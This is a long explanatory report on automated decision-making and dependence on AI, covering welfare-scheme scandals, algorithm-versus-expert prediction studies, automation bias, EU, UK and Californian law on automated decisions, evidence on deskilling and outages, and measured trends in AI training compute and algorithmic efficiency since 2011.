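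After a settlement, the government distributed about A$112 million to robodebt victims in 2022. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement with a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily (2026) put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reported that some victims had gone without food or taken their own lives.

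Robodebt used simple division, much as the selling program in the Flash Crash used a fixed percentage. A clerk who averaged the student's income by hand would have found the same false debt. The outcome depended on whether anyone had to look for evidence of her actual earnings before demanding money, and automation let the government issue notices far faster than staff could have looked for that evidence.

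In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials did review individual cases. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019, and often demanded a whole year's benefits back over a small mistake. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor and gave the official no explanation of why it had picked a case. A parliamentary inquiry reported "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The model influenced who came under suspicion, but the harsh repayment demands came from the law and from how officials and courts applied it.

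### The case for letting a formula decide

These scandals show that automated systems can decide badly, but so can people, and an institution has to choose between them. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1950s. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies in which experts and statistical formulas predicted the same things, such as a patient's diagnosis or a student's grades. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly more accurate in only a few. Formulas have the advantage of always giving the same answer for the same facts.

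When New York judges decide at a bail hearing whether to release a defendant before trial, they are legally supposed to consider the risk that the defendant won't return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on several hundred thousand such cases to predict that risk. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

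Comparing the model with the judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers got around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The model can pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The remaining 80 were all released, so the researchers can compare their record with that of the strict judge's 80. The model chose better than the strict judges did.

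In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. Both estimates rest on the extra assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

One objection is that judges may have other aims. A judge who releases a risky defendant because he is the only carer for his children may have judged the risk correctly. The researchers still found gains when they tested for several such aims, including preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparities, but they could not test for considerations missing from the data.

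Another objection is that the study was a simulation. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that this led to only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. This is evidence against the claim that adopting a score will deliver the simulated gains, but it doesn't show that the judges' own decisions were better than following the score.

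*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often overruled its recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner, which suggests that they were mostly acting on bias or mistakes rather than on something the test had missed.

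### What a human in the loop can do

Institutions often answer worries about automation by promising a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the system's result or can change it. This helps only if the person notices when the result is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence, makes that less likely. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer missed 41% of the problems it failed to point out, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges.

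Outside the laboratory, reviewers sometimes hardly intervene. From 2014 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. At the American health insurer Cigna, software flagged claims for doctors to reject. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the account.

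Reviewers of an excellent system would rarely need to change anything, so a low override rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is how reviewers respond when researchers know the system is wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates using AI recommendations that the researchers had deliberately biased by race. When the bias was severe, participants followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. Without AI advice, they had picked white and non-white candidates at similar rates.

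The result was more encouraging in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of child neglect. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about the family and presumably used it. The participants in the hiring experiment had less information and nothing at stake.

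Human reviewers who can freely override an automated system can make its decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some reviewers can improve on an automated system, but an institution can't assume that its own will.

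### The law on automated decisions

European law restricted certain automated decisions well before the current wave of AI. A 1995 EU directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by computer, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that provision in 2018. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still make them if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. It must then generally let the person have a human intervene, put their case and contest the outcome.

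The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that a member of staff was involved. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a woman who had been refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had calculated her score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. The lender in the case almost always refused applicants with poor scores.

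For Maria, this would mean that if an outside agency had produced the 12% and her bank nearly always followed such figures, the agency would have made an automated decision about her, even if a bank employee signed the refusal. The court did not say how often a lender must depart from the scores before it stops drawing strongly on them, so the position of lenders who sometimes overrule a score is still somewhat unclear.

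The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that score credit, screen job applicants, price life and health insurance or assess claims for public benefits. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee and override them, and the act mentions automation bias by name. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the delay took effect in July. Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions by computer alone in most cases, as long as they provide safeguards such as human review on request.

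The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 947, to restrict automated firing. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the bill would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss or discipline workers. If an employer relied on such a system primarily but not solely, a human would have to review and corroborate the decision, and the worker could ask to see the data behind it, according to an article reprinted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

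The bill passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, and at the start of September 2026 it was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. He vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, saying that he shared McNerney's concerns but found the proposed rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

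## Can people and organisations still manage without the systems?

An organisation can take a decision back from a computer only if somebody there can still make it. Usage figures don't measure that ability, so the evidence has to come from cases where people lose a tool because a researcher takes it away, a government bans it or the supplier's service fails.

People who do worse without a tool than with it may only have lost the benefit it added. A study of dependence has to compare how they do without the tool with how they did before they had it, or with how similar people do who never had it, but several well-known studies make neither comparison.

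### Doctors working without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors are usually judged by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did many examinations unaided.

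Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared those unaided examinations with the ones from before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, working without the AI, they found them in 22.4% of 648 patients, which is 145 people rather than the roughly 184 expected at the old rate. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

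This is the right comparison for dependence, but the study had no group of doctors who never got the AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres took patients from their waiting lists instead, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which tends to happen when the earlier rates were high partly by chance. Examinations were randomly assigned to be done with or without the AI, but every doctor had been exposed to it by then, so the random assignment doesn't help show what effect that exposure had.

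The data also don't fully support the word "deskilling" in the title. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of ability, and might be easier to correct. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change, though the study was too small to rule out a large fall.

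If the decline is real, it also casts doubt on the benefits of the AI. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such systems raise the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, but the trials compared AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, part of that gain comes from their decline. The doctors in Poland found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it over the same months.

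Other research suggests the opposite. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called its results "a reassuring signal" for this kind of AI. The Polish result is therefore a reason to run a trial in which some doctors get the AI and others don't, but it shouldn't yet be treated as established.

### Pupils who lost the chatbot

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the pupils practised mathematics in three groups. One had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another had a version designed with input from teachers to give hints instead of answers, and the third had only textbooks and notes. All of them then sat a test without AI.

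Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the textbook group but scored 17% worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils were assigned to the groups at random, so the chatbot probably caused the difference. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used it as a "crutch", getting through the practice problems without doing the thinking themselves.

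The pupils were still learning the material, so they had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. The distinction matters for policy because a doctor whose skills have slipped may recover them with practice, while a pupil who never learned algebra would still need to learn it.

By contrast, pupils who used the hint-giving version relied on it heavily and solved 127% more practice problems correctly than the textbook group. On the test, which they took without the AI, they did about as well as that group. This is the clearest evidence that heavy use needn't lead to dependence. It also weakens the main case for the product, because the extra success in practice brought no extra learning.

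The experiment was short and covered only one subject, using a 2023 model. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, raises a similar concern, but had not been peer reviewed when FutureEd, an education think tank, wrote about it.

### Finding the way and remembering facts

Many people suspect that satellite navigation has ruined their sense of direction. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 young people who drove regularly in Montreal how many hours they had used GPS in their lives, then tested them in virtual mazes without it.

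In one maze, 12 paths led out from a centre surrounded by landmarks such as a mountain range and pyramids. The drivers saw the paths two at a time and had to learn which of each pair hid an object. Some learned where the correct paths lay in relation to the landmarks. Others learned a rule, such as "when I see the pyramids, go left". The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that drivers who knew the layout could still choose correctly but those who followed the rule chose the wrong path.

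Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first trial after the change. The correlation was −0.22, so GPS experience accounted for about 5% of the variation between drivers. GPS experience showed no clear relationship with several other measures, including how fast drivers learned the maze.

People with a poor sense of direction might use GPS more, and the self-ratings that Dahmani and Bohbot used to reject this explanation can't rule it out. Heavy GPS users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower, but the ratings were a poor guide to ability. In one maze they had no relationship with performance, and in the other, drivers who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse once the paths changed.

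The researchers also retested 13 of the drivers about three years later. Those who had used GPS most since the first test had declined more on some measures, with a correlation of −0.68 on one of them. Following the same people over time is a better design, but 13 people is a very small sample, and the plausible range for that correlation was −0.91 to −0.10.

Experiments support a narrower claim. *Smartphones and Cognition*, a review of research on phones and thinking, describes one by Burnett and Lee in which half the drivers studied a map of a virtual town for as long as they liked. The other half saw it for 20 seconds and then followed spoken directions. Afterwards the researchers tested what both groups remembered. Dahmani and Bohbot summarise several such studies as showing that people guided by GPS learn less about the route than people who find their own way. Failing to learn one route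 doesn't necessarily mean losing the ability to learn routes, and the evidence for that stronger claim is so far little more than correlations.

Research on search engines and memory has had a similar history. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported four experiments. In one, students typed trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save their typing and half believed it would be erased. The Week's *Has Google made us lose our minds?* reported that the students who expected erasure were 40% more likely to remember the trivia. In another experiment, students were better at remembering which folder held a fact than at remembering the fact itself.

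The experiment varied only what the students expected, which is a sound way to test cause and effect. It shows an effect on whether people bother to memorise a particular fact, but it doesn't show that their memories got worse. It's also unclear whether the effect is specific to computers. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the study didn't involve the internet, and that writing the facts in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect.

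In another experiment from the paper, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then named the colour in which words appeared on a screen. After hard questions they were slower to name the colour of words like "Google", as if the thought of looking up the answer were distracting them. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with 234 people and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that the 2018 team had shown words more than once, used computer terms that had gone out of date since 2006, and had participants memorise a number once per block instead of before each word.

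Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, changed the design to meet those objections. After hard questions, the 89 people in the analysis averaged 821 milliseconds on computer words and 825 on other words. The results were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The idea that hard questions automatically make people think of the internet now looks weak. Neither replication repeated the experiments on saved and erased facts, so these failures don't affect the finding about memory.

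### Programmers in Italy during the ChatGPT ban

The closest thing to an experiment at work began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted until late April. Italian programmers had not chosen to give up ChatGPT, so any change in their work that programmers in nearby countries didn't share was probably due to the ban. For example, if programmers' contributions fell by 5% in Italy while rising by 1% in France, the estimated effect of the ban would be a drop of six percentage points.

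Within weeks, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the most dramatic result, a fall in output of about 50% over the first two working days. Output here meant only the chance that a programmer with an employer or other affiliation would publish a finished version of some software on a given day, which was about 2.4% to begin with. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

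Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger study of over 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code (*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, 2024). They found that the ban had no significant effect on overall output, though Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they were slow to spot, but they can't rule out that it had simply distracted them.

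Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that a few days is too short to judge. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and less experienced programmers benefited most from having it. This is roughly the reverse of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The longer period makes this the better estimate of the lasting effect, but it also allows more time for other changes in Italy.

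Both studies probably understate the effects of losing AI completely. During the ban, searches for ways around it jumped, and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, was still available.

Even so, a 6.4% fall doesn't show dependence, because it is measured against the weeks when Italians had ChatGPT, which was only about five months old. If ChatGPT had raised their productivity by about that much, the ban only returned them to their level of the previous autumn. Dependence would mean falling below that level, which neither study tested. AI models have become far more capable since 2023, so a ban today could have a much larger effect.

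### Developers who turned down work without AI

A more recent sign of dependence comes from problems with a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, METR had found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

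METR (2026) reported that more developers than before declined to take part in its study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

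The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem by reporting that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part, even for a limited number of tasks. METR did get 57 developers to take part, and it thinks the refusals affected a minority of developers and tasks. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. METR did give up on reliably estimating how much AI speeds developers up, because the missing people and tasks were probably those where AI helped most.

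The developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't show that they are unable to. They may also have been wrong about how much AI helped them, since METR has found that developers' own estimates of the speedup can be quite unreliable. Their refusal still matters, because an employer that wanted to withdraw AI might find that its programmers could manage without it but would rather leave.

It also makes dependence harder to study. Experiments need people who will give up the tool, and those who rely on it most are the least likely to volunteer. If the trend continues, researchers may have to learn mostly from cases in which people lose the tool without choosing to.

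### When a supplier fails

The most striking such case began at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a small file of new detection rules. CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of attack. To do this, it runs in the innermost part of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The new rules required 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. Many computers restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.

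CrowdStrike's checking program also had a fault, so it passed the file. The company then sent the file to all customers at once instead of trying it on a few first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was far out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations, including airlines, hospitals and banks.

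Withdrawing the file did little to fix computers that could no longer start properly. In many cases a technician had to start each computer in a special mode, delete the file by hand and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, the technician also needed a long recovery key. CrowdStrike said about 97% of the affected software was running again by 25 July, six days later. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. That estimate is rough because it comes from a model, not from the companies' accounts.

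Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Other American airlines recovered sooner. Delta's system for matching crews to flights couldn't catch up with the changes, and the company and CrowdStrike have since argued over who was to blame for the delay. Airlines assigned crews before they had computers, but they had far fewer flights to staff. Delta had come to depend on software because it had grown too large to manage without it, even if nobody there had lost a skill. Losing the software therefore left it much worse off than an airline that had never had any.

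Many family doctors in England also lost access to their appointment and records system that day. They went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. The work was slower and some patients had to wait, but surgeries kept seeing people because they had kept a way of working without the computer, and a doctor can still treat an individual patient using paper notes.

Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, had a large failure on 20 October 2025. Automated programs that maintain the addresses of its servers in Virginia interfered with each other and left the address of an important database blank. Other programs could no longer find the database, and engineers had to intervene manually. Services including Snapchat, Signal and Amazon's Ring doorbells failed, and the disruption lasted much of the day. A month later, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which carries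 traffic for many websites, cut users off from ChatGPT and X for several hours. People who turn to a chatbot when another service fails may therefore find that both relied on the same supplier.

Shared suppliers change the pattern of failures, even when they don't make failures more common. If ten hospitals each have an independent records system that fails on one day in 1,000, two or more systems will fail on the same day about once in 60 years. If all ten instead rely on one supplier's system with the same failure rate, they will all lose it together about once every three years. Each hospital loses the same number of days either way, but ambulances can't be diverted to the other hospitals when all ten are affected.

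Choosing the shared supplier can still make sense for each hospital, since it may well be cheaper and more reliable than anything the hospital could run itself. When hospitals' systems fail at the same time, the harm falls largely on patients and other hospitals, so no single hospital has much reason to take it into account. Buying from two companies may not help if both rent their computers from Amazon.

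These failures are evidence of dependence on computers in general, which had been growing for decades before chatbots. None of them required advanced AI, and the CrowdStrike software was not designed to make decisions about flights or patients.

### When losing a skill costs nothing

People have always handed tasks to tools, and usually they have been right to. Few adults with a calculator can still do long division quickly on paper, and few need to. They can spend the time they save working out which calculation to do. On this view, much of the evidence above measures the loss of skills nobody wants. People naturally get worse at a task once they stop practising it, and testing them without the tool is a poor measure of how well they work with it.

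This reply seems right for memory. Students who remembered which folder a fact was saved in, rather than the fact itself, used their effort sensibly as long as the computer kept the file. The reply also works fairly well for GPS. A driver who notices fewer landmarks loses little on most days, and if her phone dies, she can ask someone for directions.

There is also some evidence that people put the effort they save to good use. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italians took up new programming languages 8.4% less during the ban, and reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6% more once ChatGPT was back. That suggests the tool had been helping them learn and collaborate rather than making them lazy. However, the measure of learning is weak, because it counts the languages in which people produced code, and a programmer can publish code in a new language without learning it if ChatGPT wrote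 the code.

The skill that the Turkish pupils failed to gain matters even if they will always have a chatbot. School mathematics is mainly a step towards later subjects, and a pupil who can't do it unaided will struggle to tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong. Checking matters more with a chatbot than with a calculator, which almost never gives a wrong answer to the sum it receives. Chatbots do make mistakes, and people already tend to trust a computer's output over other evidence.

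Relying on the AI looks like a poor trade for the Polish doctors. Handing over a task is worthwhile if the person and the tool together do better than the person did before, but if the figures are right, the doctors found no more adenomas with the AI than they once had without it. They also still needed the skill, since the AI was off for nearly half of the examinations in the later period.

Calculators also fail one at a time. When one breaks, there is usually another on the next desk, so a society can stop practising long division without much risk. CrowdStrike's customers could not switch to the next machine, because it had crashed too. For them the old skill or procedure was a backup, and giving it up left them more exposed, even though years might pass before anyone noticed.

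Whether a fallback is worth keeping depends on how much harm a failure would do. A cinema that can't sell tickets for an afternoon loses some money, but training its staff to run a paper system would probably cost more than it saved. A hospital might be unable to treat patients without a fallback, so paper forms and a yearly drill are worth the expense. But a fallback looks like waste in any year when nothing goes wrong, and such years become more common as the system becomes more reliable.

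## How fast was AI moving in 2011, and what has driven it since?

Most tests that researchers now use to score AI systems did not exist in 2011, and few systems of that time could have taken them. Watson, for example, answered quiz clues but could not have attempted a programming task. Today's tests can also fail to distinguish between weak systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's first two GPT language models would both score 0%, even though the second was far more capable. Easy tests fail to distinguish between good systems, because all of them get nearly full marks.

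No measure of AI's general ability covers the whole period from 2011 to the present, so the comparison has to rely on narrower measures, such as how much computing power is used for AI or how often programs mislabel photographs.

### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

Even a series that covers the whole period can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a translation program gets 92% of words right in its first year, then 96%, 98% and 99% in the next three. Its accuracy rises by 4 points, then 2, then 1, so progress seems to be slowing. But the average distance between errors doubles each year, from 12.5 words to 25, 50 and 100, so progress seems to be accelerating. If those distances are plotted on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, progress looks steady.

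Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, noted that progress that slows on one measure always speeds up on another. In machine translation, for example, progress seemed to have slowed in percentage terms, but an extra point of accuracy arguably adds much more to a translator's usefulness at 90% than at 30%.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has the right scale for measuring AI. Speed has a natural unit, so a runner who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Footballing ability has no such unit, and a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Test scores have the same weakness. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better.

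The choice of questions also distorts benchmark scores. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of a model that suddenly solves 60 more of FrontierMath's 300 problems. Its score rises by 20 points whether it has become much better at mathematics or has learned one skill that all 60 problems happen to need.

Switching to a more natural-looking unit, such as the length of task a model can complete, does not solve this problem. Lewis points out that if ability rose in proportion to task length, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it.

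The argument rules out the claim that AI's general ability is improving twice as fast as in 2011. It still allows rankings, as well as claims about things people can count.

### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can be counted, but developers often keep the figure secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives estimates for more than 100 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, roughly matching Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, training compute doubled every four to nine months.

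The faster rate has lasted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, used three times as much data and found that training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. It suggested summarising several such trends as 4- to 5-fold growth a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020.

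Over fifteen years, doubling every 20 months multiplies compute by 512 (2^9), while growing by a factor of 4.5 each year multiplies it by about six billion (4.5^15). The second result is very sensitive to the growth rate. A factor of 4 gives about one billion, and a factor of 5 gives about 30 billion.

A comparison with 2011 depends as much on when growth in compute sped up as on how much it sped up. Sevilla and colleagues got almost the same results whether they started the faster period in 2010 or in 2012, and they had only 19 systems from the 58 years before 2010. The baseline year therefore falls at about the time the growth rate changed. Measured in doublings per year, compute now grows more than three times as fast as in 2005, but only about as fast as in 2013.

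Growth in training compute has slowed for the largest models. Epoch AI found that among models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out, compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. One possible reason is that early deep-learning researchers used far less computing power than they could have obtained, so they could expand quickly until they needed large, dedicated clusters of chips. Epoch was not confident in this explanation, and it could not rule out that growth among notable models in general had accelerated.

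Short periods are a poor guide to the trend in compute. An OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found compute doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Another researcher concluded that growth had then stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, used an exceptional amount of compute for its time, so growth looks very fast when a series ends with it and very slow when a series starts with it.

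Most of the growth in training compute now comes from companies spending more, rather than from better chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives about 5.2-fold a year, close to the growth in compute itself. If training costs kept rising at that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on training one model would spend $4.3 billion on its successor three years later.

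### What AlexNet changed

More compute does not necessarily produce better results. Results from the ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010 to 2017, show how well programs recognized images during the years when compute growth took off. Programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. A program had five guesses per photograph and made an error if none of them was right.

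| Year | Winner's error rate | Fall in percentage points | Share of previous year's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

The winner in 2012 was AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. AlexNet learned its own features from the raw pixels instead of relying on hand-designed ones. In training, it predicted the label of a photograph, compared its prediction with the correct label and slightly adjusted its 60 million internal weights to reduce the error. It went through the whole collection about 90 times. Its first layer learned to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combined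 these into more complex patterns.

Networks of this type dated from the 1980s, but the scale was new. ImageNet supplied far more labelled pictures than earlier collections, and two graphics cards made for video games supplied enough computing power to train the network in less than a week. The runner-up in 2012, which relied on hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the winning entry of 2011. The older approach had stalled, so the year's improvement came from the change of method. Most entrants switched to deep networks the following year.

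Progress sped up after 2011, whether it is measured in percentage points or as the share of errors removed. By both measures, winners improved more in each year from 2012 to 2015 than in 2011. The biggest fall in points was in 2012, while the biggest proportional fall was in 2015. After that, yearly gains in points could only get smaller, since a program with an error rate of 3% can improve by at most three points.

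This is only one task, and the contest covers just one year of progress before the break. Grace's review lends the break some support. She found that progress in machine learning, measured in percentage accuracy, had slowed steeply over recent decades but had lately sped up on some vision tasks.

### Doing more with the same compute

Researchers also learned to get the same results with less computing. They measure this algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance.

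The broadest survey of the years up to 2011 is Grace's, which covered six areas of algorithms research. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. A 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%, so each year's best program would have beaten the previous year's by a modest margin. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year. Some programs for planning and scheduling problems roughly doubled in speed every year, while solvers for a type of logic puzzle improved by only 5% to 15% a year.

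Overall, Grace concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, usually through many small improvements. She warned that such figures are probably optimistic because people tend to report on the problems where progress is fast.

For deep learning, OpenAI's Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet. By 2019 it took 44 times less than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. The two savings multiply, so matching AlexNet became nearly 500 times cheaper.

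Counted in doublings, algorithms contributed about one and a half times as much as hardware, whereas in Grace's survey they contributed between half as much and the same amount. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that algorithms had begun to improve faster, because Hernandez and Brown chose a task that had attracted a lot of investment, and most of Grace's areas were quite different from it. Their measure also leaves out AlexNet's own advance, since it starts only once someone has reached the chosen level.

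Estimates for language models are higher and much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares three estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. This means it falls by a factor of roughly 3 to 4 each year. One of the three estimates is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Ho and colleagues estimated the saving in two steps. They gave each model a single capability score, *C*, based on its results in many tests, and assumed that

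*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. First they estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation differ in size but share a training method. This gave 0.168. Then they found that *b* had risen by 0.297 a year among leading models. Reaching a fixed score therefore took e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, less compute each year.

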